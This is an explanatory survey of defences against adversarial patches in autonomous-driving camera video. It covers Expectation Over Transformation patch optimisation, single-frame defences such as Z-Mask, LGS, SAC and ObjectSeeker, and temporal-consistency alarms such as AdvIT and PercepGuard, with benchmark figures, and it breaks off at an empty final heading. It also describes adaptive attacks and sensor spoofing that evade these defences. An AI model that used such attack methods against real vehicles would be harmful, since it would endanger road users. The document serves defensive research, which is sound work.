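# Detecting and locating adversarial patches in driving video through consistency between frames

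## Adversarial patches in driving video and what a sequence of frames adds

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, optimised against a neural network, that corrupts the network's output when it appears in the camera's view. An attacker can print one on ordinary paper and stick it to a road sign, a billboard or the back of a van. A passer-by would take it for a garish sticker, but it can make a camera-based driving system fail to detect a stop sign. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and an image-recognition network labelled the image "banana" with 97% confidence. After they laid a printed patch on the table, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

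Besides patches, physical attacks on vision systems include printed clothing, projected light and sound (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*). Patches get most of the attention because they are cheap and need no access to the car's computer. Most defences against them are single-frame defences, which examine each image without using earlier ones. But a car's camera produces video, and the order of the frames provides evidence that no single image contains.

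### What the networks output

The banana network performs image classification, which gives one label to a whole picture. Driving needs object detection, which finds each object in the scene and outputs a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class such as "stop sign", and a confidence score.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, attacked the YOLO v2 detector. YOLO v2 divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. For each box, it estimates the probability that the box contains an object and a probability for each of 80 classes. It multiplies the object probability by the highest class probability, discards every box whose product falls below a threshold, and removes near-duplicates from the rest.

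An attacker can hide a stop sign by pushing the score of every box on the sign below the threshold. Eykholt and colleagues did this by minimising the highest stop-sign probability across all boxes in all cells. In outdoor tests, the detector missed the sign in 72.5% of video frames when they covered it with an adversarial poster, and in 63.5% when they used stickers.

A different attack changes an object's label, leaving the box in place but with the wrong class. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues give the example of a car that stops on a highway because its detector has labelled the vehicle in front a person. They also list a third aim, creating an object where none exists. A defence that uses video can still follow the box of a relabelled object, but it has no box to follow when the object is hidden.

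Semantic segmentation assigns a class (road, pavement, car, sky) to every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, pasted patches of 200 by 200 pixels into street scenes and caused pixels outside the patch, in the middle of the road, to be labelled as classes such as "fence" and "sidewalk". Patches against detectors can also affect areas they do not cover, suppressing the detection of most objects in an image. A defence may therefore notice errors in one part of the image while the patch is in another, so detecting an attack and locating the patch are separate tasks.

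### One printed pattern, many viewpoints

In 2017 it was reasonable to doubt that adversarial examples threatened a moving car. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed stop signs with adversarial noise added and photographed them from two distances. With the noise from one attack method, the detector found the signs 45% as often as clean prints at 0.5 metres, but 96% as often at 1.5 metres. Because an approaching car sees a sign from many distances, they expected it to read the sign correctly in most frames. They left open whether anyone could build a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions.

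Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that one could. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, puts the variation in viewpoint inside the optimisation. For patches, the problem reads:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;\gamma\sim\Gamma}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{adv}\big(f(A(x,\delta,\gamma)),\,y_{adv}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $x$ is an image drawn from a collection $X$ of scenes, and $\gamma$ is a random change of position, scale, angle and lighting drawn from a range $\Gamma$. The operator $A$ applies the change to the patch and pastes the result into the image, $f$ is the network under attack, and $y_{adv}$ is the output the attacker wants. The attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ decreases as the network's output gets closer to $y_{adv}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the scenes and changes.

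Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the attacker samples a number of transformations, averages the gradients (the directions in which each pixel should change to lower the loss), adjusts the patch and repeats, as *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes. The transformations in *Vision Transformers* (2025) are rotations of up to 20 degrees either way, sizes from 25% to 125% of the original, brightness shifts of 0.1, contrast between 0.8 and 1.2, and added random noise.

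One printed patch works from many viewpoints because it is optimised over random draws of scale, tilt and scene. A fine texture that fools the network at only one scale lowers the loss in few of those draws, so the optimisation favours features that still work after resizing and tilting. Because the scenes vary too, the attacker doesn't need to know in advance where the patch will hang. Athalye and colleagues used this method to colour a 3D-printed turtle and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs, another wrong class in 16, and a turtle in two.

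But the guarantee holds only on average. A patch can fail at distances that the attacker rarely sampled, and Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, measured how a patch's strength varies with distance on a real approach. The formula also scores each image separately, with no term for the previous frame, so an attacker who minimises it gets a patch that works often but whose errors need not look plausible as a sequence. Video defences rely on this omission, but they cannot safely do so forever, since an attacker can add a term for steadiness and even ordinary patches can have lasting effects. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports average runs of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive failed frames.

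### Scores, masks and the time per frame

Nearly all the measurements in this field are based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. For example, if a true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

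A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the true box reaches a set level, usually 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall for one class as a number between 0 and 1, and mAP (mean average precision) is its mean over all classes. The IoU level matters when comparing papers. Wu and colleagues report an mAP of 0.562 for their undefended detector at the 0.5 level, but 0.371 when they average over stricter levels up to 0.95.

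The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true pixels of each class by their union, then averages the results across classes. Shekhar and colleagues used it to show how much a patch's effect depends on the network it was optimised against. A patch optimised against BiSeNetV2 cut that network's mIoU to 0.299, compared with 0.684 for a patch of random noise. With the same patch, another network, PIDNet-L, scored 0.899, almost the same as with random noise.

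The attack success rate is the share of frames or trials in which the patch achieves its aim. The same attack can look very different depending on which of the two a paper counts. A patch that hides a sign in 72.5% of frames leaves it visible in 16 or 17 frames out of 60, and a few of those may be enough for a car to recognize the sign.

Defences that remove a patch use a mask, which maps the pixels or feature positions they classify as part of the patch, and then blank out those positions. Features are the intermediate values inside the network. Mask-IoU measures the overlap between the predicted and true patch areas. Most of the computation usually goes into the inference pass, one forward run of the vision network on one frame. Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2023), in *Attention-Based Real-Time Defenses for Physical Adversarial Attacks in Vision Applications*, point out that defences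 which find the patch from values deep inside the network need a second pass on the masked image, because the patch's influence has already spread by the time they detect it.

The camera's frame rate limits how many times a car can run its detector on each image. A new image arrives every 50 milliseconds at 20 frames a second, and every 33.3 milliseconds at 30. In *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, Mu (2024) ran an undefended detector, YOLOv5s, at 63 frames a second on a T4 graphics processor, or 15.9 milliseconds per pass. Two passes take 31.7 milliseconds. At 30 frames a second, that leaves 1.6 milliseconds for computing the mask and for everything else the processor has to do. At 20 frames a second, it leaves 18.3 milliseconds, and a third pass would use nearly all of that.

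These numbers depend on the hardware and the network. Wu and colleagues cite a looser standard, a perception deadline of 100 milliseconds, as representative. A system that takes 80 milliseconds per frame meets that deadline, but it can process only 12.5 frames a second and must skip the rest. Skipping frames hurts any defence that compares them, because the scene changes more between the frames that remain.

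### Three clues in a sequence of frames

In an invented example, a car drives at 36 km/h towards a stop sign while its camera records 20 frames a second, so the sign gets half a metre nearer with each frame. It is 34.5 metres away in frame 1 and 5 metres away in frame 60. The sign is 0.75 metres wide, stands 2.5 metres to the right of the camera's path and has a patch 0.3 metres wide at its centre. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, an object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ appears $1000\,W/Z$ pixels wide, so the sign grows from 22 pixels wide to 150.

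A patch can cause an abrupt change in the detector's output that nothing in the scene explains. Suppose the detector finds the sign in frames 1 to 30 with a confidence of about 0.8. In frame 31 the patch takes effect, the confidence drops to 0.1 and the box vanishes. The sign was 37.5 pixels wide and should now be 38.5, it is nowhere near the edge of the image, and no lorry has pulled in front of it.

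The general principle is temporal consistency, which means that what the system reports now should be physically plausible given earlier frames. *AD$^2$* (2026) describes it as coherent perception across successive time steps in normal driving. Engineers used the idea before anyone applied it to patches. For example, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a monitor that flags objects that keep appearing and disappearing from one frame to the next. Mu's defence, ADAV, applies the principle to patches by comparing the detector's current output with its output half a second earlier.

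An abrupt change in the detector's output can trigger an alarm. It shows when something went wrong, and perhaps which object was affected, but not where the patch is in the image. It can also be seen only if an earlier output was correct. If the patch had worked from frame 1, the sign would never have appeared in the output and there would have been no change to notice. Detectors also occasionally miss real objects, so the system must either wait a few frames before raising an alarm or accept false alarms. In the example, the car travels half a metre during each frame of waiting.

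Some cars on sale may not need an alarm in this case. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published hiding attacks on four commercial vehicle models, and 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle had no effect. One likely reason is that these systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. Such a car would have stored the sign well before frame 31, and a hiding attack would have to succeed at every moment when a detection could enter the memory. Memory is less useful for pedestrians, because they move and a stored position soon becomes outdated. It also helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, since a single false detection is enough to store it.

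**Motion that contradicts the label.** Now suppose the patch relabels the sign. From frame 31 the detector still outputs a box around it, with the class "truck". A tracker, the software that links boxes belonging to the same object across frames, produces a track: the sequence of that object's boxes over time. Between frames 31 and 40 the box widens from 38.5 to 50 pixels while the car advances 4.5 metres. For a stationary object, those figures fix the real width:

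$$W=\frac{4.5}{1000\,(1/38.5-1/50)}\approx 0.75\ \text{metres}$$

No truck is that narrow. A real truck, 2.5 metres wide, could produce the same boxes only by moving towards the car at about 84 km/h, about eight metres to the right of the camera's path.

Man and colleagues built their alarm, PercepGuard, on this kind of mismatch, though it learns from examples how people, cars and other classes move and does no explicit geometry. The mismatch identifies the object with the wrong label, which abrupt change cannot always do, but it does not outline the patch, so this method is also an alarm. Its advantage is that it needs no clean frame from before the attack, because a sign labelled "truck" from frame 1 onwards still doesn't move like a truck. It misses a patch that turns the stop sign into a speed-limit sign of similar size, because both classes stand still beside the road and the motion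 fits either label. It also misses a patch that hides the sign altogether, because there is no track to check.

The printed patch stays on the sign regardless of what the detector outputs. It is 20 pixels wide in frame 40, and in frame 41 it is 20.7 pixels wide and about 6 pixels further to the right. A defence that has found the patch once can therefore look for it near its previous position instead of searching the whole image again.

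A patch persists and moves smoothly between frames, which helps to locate it. This is a poor way to detect a patch, though, because trees and billboards persist and move smoothly too. Another method has to establish that the pattern is a patch and supply the first mask. Rossolini and colleagues use a single-frame defence for this, and their own method, ACAT, then follows the patch through later frames.

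A patch can move smoothly and still move far between frames. Ignoring any vertical movement, a mask left where it was in frame 40 has an IoU of 0.54 with the patch in frame 41. Between frames 59 and 60, when the sign is close and moves 45 pixels to the right, the IoU falls to 0.11, so a fixed mask would miss most of the patch just when the patch is largest. The defence has to move the mask with the patch, either by recognising the patch's signature in the new frame or by using optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has moved between two frames. It also needs a rule for dropping the mask, because the car passes the sign a few frames after frame 60, and a mask that remained would blank out ordinary road.

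## Z-Mask and other single-frame defences: finding a patch and paying for a second pass

Z-Mask is the single-frame defence that gives ACAT its first mask. In *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) built Z-Mask on an effect that other researchers had already noticed. A patch causes over-activation, meaning unusually large values inside the network at the positions it covers. Earlier detectors added up the values in one layer and raised an alarm when the sum passed a threshold. This method can detect a patch but not locate it. Z-Mask keeps track of the positions, so it can output a mask as well as an alarm.

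### From over-activation to a mask

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, and each channel records how strongly one feature appears at every position. The grids are fine in shallow layers, near the input, and coarse in deep layers, where each value depends on a large part of the image.

Some channels normally have higher values than others, so Z-Mask first converts each value into a measure of how unusual it is. Rossolini and colleagues ran the network on 500 clean images and recorded the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel in the layers they had chosen. A new value $h$ then gets the Z-score

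$$z=\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}$$

For example, if a channel has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a value of 3.0 has a Z-score of 13.

Clean images contain isolated high scores too, whereas a patch produces a connected block of them. Z-Mask separates the two with a series of averaging steps:

$$a_i=R\big(A_i(R(z))\big)\odot\frac{a_{i-1}}{\lVert a_{i-1}\rVert_\infty},\qquad a_0=1$$

$A_i$ replaces each score with the average over a window around it. In a window of 10 by 10 positions, a lone 13 surrounded by zeros averages 0.13, while a full block of 13s averages 13. $R$ resizes the grid to a fixed size, $\odot$ means multiplication position by position, and the denominator is the largest absolute value from the previous step. The windows get smaller at each step, so the early steps pick out a broad region and the later ones sharpen its outline. Z-Mask then averages the absolute results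 over all channels, which gives one heatmap per layer.

Z-Mask merges these into a shallow heatmap $H_S$ and a deep heatmap $H_D$ by taking the highest value at each position. The shallow heatmap has sharp outlines but highlights harmless objects too. The deep one is blurry but more reliable, because over-activation from harmless objects tends to fade before it reaches the deep layers. Z-Mask therefore uses $H_D$ to select a region and $H_S$ to draw its outline. It applies a soft threshold to $H_D$, multiplies the result by $H_S$, and applies another soft threshold to get a provisional mask $\tilde M$ with values between 0 and 1. Together, the two thresholds have only eight parameters, which Rossolini and colleagues fitted on images with patches in known positions. Some of those patches were deliberately weak, to imitate the lower over-activation of printed patches.

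The alarm depends on the average strength of both heatmaps inside the provisional mask:

$$d=\frac{\lVert H_S\odot H_D\odot\tilde M\rVert_1}{\lVert\tilde M\rVert_1}$$

If $d$ exceeds a set threshold, Z-Mask blacks out every pixel where $\tilde M$ is above 0.5. Otherwise it leaves the image alone.

### Why the network has to run again

Z-Mask needs the deep layers to tell a patch from a harmless object, so it can't avoid a second pass, in which the network processes the masked image from the beginning. Blanking the patch's positions in a deep layer would not be enough because, as Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) explain in *Segment and Complete*, a small patch can disturb features far outside its own outline. Those disturbed features would remain.

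When $d$ stays below the threshold, the image hasn't changed and the system can keep the first output. The second pass runs only in frames where the alarm goes off, but the car must have time for it in every frame, since an attack can begin in any of them.

### How well Z-Mask works

Rossolini and colleagues tested Z-Mask on Cityscapes, a standard set of driving images. Their largest patch measured 600 by 300 pixels, about 9% of the image. It cut the mIoU of one segmentation network, BiseNet, from 0.687 to 0.220, counting only the pixels outside the patch. Z-Mask raised the score to 0.621. A patch of random noise the same size gave 0.653 with no defence, so about half of the remaining loss comes from covering part of the street. On clean images, Z-Mask lowered the score only slightly, from 0.687 to 0.684.

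Z-Mask also worked for object detection. On everyday photographs, a patch of 150 by 150 pixels cut the mAP of the Faster R-CNN detector from 0.357 to 0.140, and Z-Mask raised it back to 0.302. The team tested printed patches on APRICOT, a collection of about 1,000 photographs that each contain one. With Faster R-CNN, $d$ separated those photographs from clean ones with a score of 0.986, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clean photographs came from a different collection, though, so part of that score may reflect other differences between the two sets.

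The most encouraging result comes from adaptive attacks, in which Rossolini and colleagues optimised some patches to corrupt the mask and others to keep $d$ below the alarm threshold, while still trying to fool the network. Neither kind did more damage than ordinary patches, and the ones that escaped the alarm had little effect on the segmentation. A patch has to cause less over-activation to avoid detection, which weakens the attack. This pattern was observed but not proved, and the team could not explain why some layers over-activate more than others.

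Small patches are a more likely weakness. With the Cityscapes settings, the smallest averaging window covers about 55 by 109 pixels of the original image, and the smallest patch in those tests was 300 by 150 pixels. The patch in the earlier stop-sign example is 20 pixels wide in frame 40 and 60 pixels wide in frame 60. At 20 pixels wide, it would fill about 7% of the smallest window, so averaging would heavily dilute its score.

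### Other ways to remove a patch

Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) avoids the second pass by filtering the image before the network runs. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) assumes that patches contain denser fine detail than ordinary scenes. LGS measures how sharply the image changes at each pixel, scales the result to a number $g$ between 0 and 1, and averages $g$ over overlapping windows of 15 by 15 pixels. Where the average exceeds 0.1, it multiplies each pixel in the window by $1-2.3g$, or by zero if that is negative, so any pixel there with $g$ above 0.43 turns black. Patches covering 2% of the image cut a classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and LGS restored it to 70.9%.

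An attacker can respond to LGS with a smoother patch. Naseer and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, and it succeeded on 18% of images, compared with 88% without LGS. But when Liu and colleagues ran the same type of attack against an object detector, LGS gave almost no protection. With LGS, the detector's mAP was 35.2% against ordinary patches of 100 by 100 pixels and 15.9% against adaptive ones, while the undefended detector scored 14.4%.

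Liu and colleagues' own defence, Segment and Complete (SAC), uses a separate network trained to mark patch pixels. Because an attacker may corrupt that network's output too, SAC adds a step called shape completion. This step compares every square of certain sizes with the marked pixels and covers each square that differs from them by no more than a set fraction. If the true patch is a square of one of those sizes and the marking is close enough, the final mask is certain to cover all of it. SAC scored 45.0% mAP in the test where LGS scored 35.2%, and 44.0% against the strongest adaptive attack its developers could find. Most of that resistance came from training the marking network on patches designed to fool it. With neither that training nor shape completion, the score was 18.7%.

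SAC's weakness is that it relies on what it has learned a patch looks like. In tests by Wu and colleagues, it cut the success rate of a square, noisy patch on people from 0.587 to 0.124. But for four stop-sign attacks, each attack's success rate was the same to three decimal places with and without SAC, which suggests that it masked little or nothing.

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) similarly detects patch pixels and repaints them with the mean pixel value, without retraining the network it protects. It relies on patches being highly textured and unlike natural images. Wu and colleagues did not test PatchZero, but they point out that smooth or irregular patches, and patches that cover much of the target, can defeat this kind of defence.

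*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends a detector without locating the patch. It draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image and runs the detector twice for each line, blacking out a different side each time. If a line misses the patch, one of those two runs has the whole patch blacked out, so nothing printed on it can affect the result. The method then discards duplicate boxes and combines the rest. For some objects, Xiang and colleagues can prove that no single patch of a given size, placed anywhere within a given range of positions, will prevent ObjectSeeker from detecting at least part of the object.

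The proof is of little use when the patch sits in the middle of the target. In the stop-sign example, the patch is 0.3 metres wide and the sign is 0.75 metres wide. A vertical line that clears the patch leaves the detector at most 0.225 metres, or 30% of the sign's width, from which to recognise the sign. For one patch on cars, Wu and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.913 both with and without ObjectSeeker.

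### The cost in detector runs

Wu and colleagues measured the running time of several of these defences as a multiple of one plain run of their YOLO detector. They also included JPEG compression, which may damage the patch by discarding fine detail. The last three columns give attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Defence | Time per image, in plain detector runs | mAP with no patch | Stop-sign patch | Smooth stop-sign patch | Square patch on a person |
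|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.562 | 0.728 | 0.375 | 0.587 |
| LGS | 1.1 | 0.472 | 0.521 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| SAC | 5.6 | 0.558 | 0.728 | 0.375 | 0.124 |
| JPEG compression | 6.7 | 0.537 | 0.751 | 0.360 | 0.567 |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6 | 0.557 | 0.651 | 0.287 | 0.336 |

On the small in-car computer that Wu and colleagues used, a run without a defence takes about 15 milliseconds. If the same ratios hold there, SAC would take about 84 milliseconds per image and ObjectSeeker about 1.4 seconds. A car at 36 km/h travels 14 metres in 1.4 seconds. At 20 frames a second, only LGS would finish within the 50 milliseconds between frames. But LGS has the lowest accuracy on clean images, and the smooth patch worked slightly better with it than without it.

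*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested its attack, JackZebra, against LGS partly because LGS is fast. The attacker drives in front of the victim and switches between patches on a screen on the back of the car to steer the victim towards a different destination. In simulation, LGS added 10.7 milliseconds per frame. The attacker still led the victim to the chosen destination on 9 of 14 routes, down from 13 without LGS. In four of the five failed attacks, the victim covered 98–99% of the attacker's route before drifting off it. After filtering, the image still changed 10.3 times as sharply inside the patch as in its surroundings.

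But this was probably not a fair test of LGS. Sun and colleagues replaced the original darkening step with a Gaussian blur, using a standard deviation of 0.2 and a window three pixels wide. If the 0.2 is in pixels, as is usual, each pixel keeps more than 99.99% of its value, so the filter barely changes the image. The patch's sharp detail would survive this blur even if the attack were not robust.

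### Eleven defences on the same patches

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the patches, detectors and images all differ. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences on a shared set of 94 patches, made with 13 attack methods against 11 detectors. The main test measured how well each detector found people with patches on them. Average precision was 30.7% with no defence. NutNet, which uses a generative model to find regions that don't resemble ordinary images, had the best result, 76.5%, and took 71 milliseconds per image. PAD, which uses a large segmentation model, reached 76.1% but took 32 seconds per image.

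LGS scored 71.6%, SAC 60.9% and Z-Mask 56.7%, although Z-Mask had clearly beaten LGS against large patches on Cityscapes. Z-Mask, which was made for convolutional networks, did worst with a transformer-based detector. Average precision there was 30.7%, and only 6.4% against the most damaging patch. Speed also depends heavily on the implementation. LGS took 832 milliseconds per image in this benchmark, nearly 80 times as long as Sun and colleagues measured for their version.

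Zheng and colleagues also found that how accurately a defence locates patches is a poor predictor of how well it protects the detector. NAPGuard, a network trained to detect patches, produced the masks that best matched the true patch areas. NutNet's masks were only average, but attacks succeeded least often against it. Against one attack, NAPGuard's mask overlap was 65% and NutNet's was 21%, but the detector's average precision was almost the same with each, at 74.4% and 72.3%.

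One explanation is that a mask can break an attack without covering the whole patch. Mask-IoU also counts all wrongly masked pixels equally, whether they show empty road or a pedestrian. The difference matters for PAD, which found and removed the printed patches that Zheng and colleagues photographed, but often mistook people for patches and masked the people too.

Adaptive attacks changed the ranking. SAC was easy to bypass, despite its developers' results, and adding a smoothness term to the attack's objective was enough to weaken LGS. Z-Mask held up better because, as Rossolini and colleagues had argued, suppressing over-activation makes the patch less harmful. PAD was also largely unaffected, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to how hard it is to compute useful gradients through its large model. That is weaker evidence of security, since an attacker might find a way to optimise the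 patch without those gradients.

Patches designed to look natural, such as a picture of a dog, also got past most of the defences. These attacks were weak, leaving average precision above 70% even without a defence, but the defences recovered little of what was lost. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the defences had not learned to recognise patches of this kind. Many researchers had blamed a lack of fine detail, but Zheng and colleagues found about as much fine detail in these patches as in others. Retraining also supports their conclusion, as it raised SAC's score from 4.2% to 71.3% against a cloak-like pattern that was not in the new training set.

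### What is lost between frames

All these defences process each frame independently. In the stop-sign example, if Z-Mask finds the patch in frame 40 and masks it, it discards the mask before processing frame 41. It therefore has to repeat the search and run the network twice in every frame for as long as the attack lasts.

It also discards the alarm score. If $d$ is just above the threshold in frame 40 and just below it in frame 41, the mask disappears and the patch takes effect, even though a pattern stuck to a sign cannot disappear between frames. It discards the detector's earlier boxes too, so a single-frame defence cannot notice that a sign visible for 30 frames has vanished.

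Discarding the mask after each frame has one advantage. If Z-Mask covers a pedestrian by mistake, the error lasts 50 milliseconds unless the next search repeats it. A defence that carries its mask forward could keep the pedestrian hidden for much longer.

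## PercepGuard and other alarms that check whether detections fit the preceding frames

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is an early alarm based on temporal consistency. It estimates the optical flow between an earlier frame and the current one, then moves the earlier frame's pixels accordingly to make a pseudo frame, an estimate of the current view made entirely from old pixels. It runs the network on both the pseudo frame and the real frame, and treats a large difference between the outputs as a sign of attack.

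For object detection, Xiao and colleagues took each box in the pseudo frame, found its highest IoU with any box in the real frame, and averaged the results. If the pseudo frame has four boxes, and three match boxes in the real frame with an IoU of 0.9 while the fourth has no counterpart, the average drops from about 0.9 to 0.675. The comparison ignores class labels, so it can't detect a relabelled object whose box stays the same. It also can't detect an invented object, because it averages only over the boxes in the pseudo frame.

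The attacks in these tests were faint pixel changes computed separately for each frame. They fooled the network on the frame they were made for, but usually not on a pseudo frame built from a different one. For object detection, AdvIT separated attacked frames from clean ones with scores of 0.97 to 1, where 0.5 is chance. The tests limited how much the attacker could change each pixel's brightness, a limit that printed patches don't have, and AdvIT did worse when larger changes were allowed. With one earlier frame, its score fell from 0.983 at a limit of 2 brightness levels out of 255 to 0.835 at 32 levels. Using five earlier frames raised the score at 32 levels to about 0.95.

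Xiao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that optimised each change to fool the network on the pseudo frames too. They added random noise to the optical flow to make this harder, and the attacker averaged over 30 draws of the noise. The detection rate hardly changed.

A printed patch is different because it also appears in the earlier frame. The optical flow carries it to the right place in the pseudo frame, and if the attacker used Expectation Over Transformation, the patch has been optimized to withstand small shifts and changes of size. The network then makes the same mistake on both images, so the outputs agree. Man and colleagues also raise this objection.

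In the stop-sign example, AdvIT might even miss the moment when the sign vanishes, because it compares the detector's output for frame 31 with the output for a version of frame 30 enlarged to look like frame 31. The detector found the sign in the original frame 30, but at the enlarged size the patch may already hide the sign, and the two outputs would then match.

Patches can also corrupt the optical flow. Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Defenses*, tried to protect flow networks with LGS and with ILP, another method that finds and removes patches. Both defenses made the flow less accurate on clean scenes and, under attack, made every tested network except FlowNetC less robust.

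AdvIT takes between 0.03 and 0.4 seconds, so at 20 frames a second only its fastest versions finish before the next frame. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Training for Video Action Recognition* (2022) points out that AdvIT can only detect whether a video is adversarial.

### Waiting until the tracker forgets

A car's tracker deletes an object only after $R$ frames without a matching detection, so missing the object in one frame may not affect the driving. Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, based an alarm on $R$. They reasoned that the alarm should ignore an attack that ends before the tracker deletes the object, because such an attack has little effect on the driving.

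Their method runs the detector on each frame and on a copy with coarser colour values. A fragile adversarial pattern may not survive the change, in which case the two sets of boxes differ. The method measures the difference as a distance $D_i$, in which small boxes count for less, and compares it with a threshold $\theta$:

$$I=\prod_{i=1}^{R}\mathbf{1}[D_i>\theta]$$

Each factor is 1 if the distance exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, so the alarm goes off only if all $R$ frames look suspicious. Chai, Lu and Velipasalar (2021) use this form in the conference version of *Weighted Average Precision*. The 2020 formula multiplied signs instead, so if two of three frames were normal, their negative signs would cancel and trigger the alarm.

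Li and Velipasalar set $R$ to 3 because the best tracker attack they knew of needed three frames. The rule raised detection accuracy from 72.1% to 85.4% against a standard optimised attack, and from 68.1% to 73.8% against simple changes in brightness. They altered the images digitally in both cases and did not test patches.

The waiting rule should carry over to patches better than the test it relies on. Patches optimised to survive changes in brightness and contrast may also survive coarser colours, just as one stop-sign patch survived JPEG compression in the tests by Wu and colleagues. If a suitable test flagged the patch from frame 31 onwards, the waiting rule would trigger the alarm in frame 33, after the car had travelled only one more metre.

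### PercepGuard: an object that moves like something else

PercepGuard ignores the pixels and examines only the tracks. Each box in a track gives four numbers, $b_i=(x_i,y_i,h_i,w_i)$, for the position of its centre, its height and its width. Man and colleagues feed these into an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary $g$:

$$g_i=G(b_i,\,g_{i-1}),\qquad c'=\arg\max_k\,C(g_i)_k$$

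$G$ combines the new box with the previous summary, $C$ converts the summary into a probability for each class, and $c'$ is the most probable class. If the track is long enough and $c'$ differs from the detector's label, the system raises an alarm. Each update uses only the new box and the previous summary, so the system doesn't have to store old frames or reread the whole track.

In ordinary driving, a person's bounding box is tall and narrow, usually appears near the side of the image, and drifts outwards as the camera car passes. The box around a car in front is wider and tends to stay near the centre.

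Man and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off after four or five frames, which they describe as 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their videos had only five frames a second, so five frames covered about a second of driving. At 30 frames a second, the same number of frames would contain about a sixth of the motion, so the LSTM might need more frames.

The main tests used BDD100K, a collection of real driving videos from the United States. Man and colleagues selected about 5,000 tracks of bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. With no attack, the LSTM predicted the correct class 95% of the time, for a false-positive rate of 5%. The researchers then optimised patches to make the detector label cars as people.

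Ordinary patches almost never got past PercepGuard. An adaptive attacker also optimises the patch to make the LSTM choose "person". The patch then has to change the shape of the box, for example from wide to tall, as well as its label. It can't easily move the box elsewhere, because the patch has to stay on the car.

When one car follows another at a steady 30 mph, changing the shape of the front car's box can be enough to make it pass as a pedestrian's. The box barely moves in the image, just like the box of a pedestrian standing in front of a stopped car. The boxes alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart, but the following car's speed is, because no pedestrian stays a fixed distance ahead of a car doing 30 mph.

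Man and colleagues therefore added two velocities to each box: the car's own velocity and the object's velocity relative to the car. Each velocity is three numbers and the box is four, so the LSTM gets ten inputs per frame. To obtain the velocities, they recorded 1,000 videos in CARLA, a driving simulator, and labelled vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs.

The table shows results for patches in images of 416 by 416 pixels. In the last three rows, the attacker also falsifies readings from the car's speed sensor, its LiDAR (a laser distance sensor), or both.

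| Test | Patch size in pixels | Cars relabelled as people | Relabelled cars that PercepGuard detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, ordinary attack | 60 × 60 | 92.9% | 100% |
| BDD100K, adaptive attack | 20 × 20 | 73.3% | 98.7% |
| BDD100K, adaptive attack | 40 × 40 | 80.5% | 90.3% |
| BDD100K, adaptive attack | 60 × 60 | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| CARLA with velocities, adaptive attack | 60 × 60 | 88.8% | 99.4% |
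| The same, with false LiDAR readings | 60 × 60 | 89.9% | 97.9% |
| The same, with false speed readings | 60 × 60 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| The same, with both | 60 × 60 | 90.9% | 72.7% |

The rise from 85.7% to 99.4% probably overstates how much the velocities help. It compares five classes in real videos with three in a simulation, and the simulated task may be easier. The rows within CARLA are better evidence. False speed readings did much more damage than false LiDAR readings, which makes sense because the LSTM can estimate relative speed from how a box grows or shrinks, but not the car's own speed.

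Man and colleagues report 99% detection of adaptive attacks and 5% false positives in their abstract, but these figures also come from different tests. The 99% is from CARLA, where the false-positive rate was 8%.

The version of PercepGuard without velocities failed more often against a much larger attack. When Man and colleagues simulated a projector that could alter more than half of the image, this version detected only 42.4% of the relabelled cars in BDD100K. The version with velocities detected 96.9% in CARLA.

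### Comparisons and road trials

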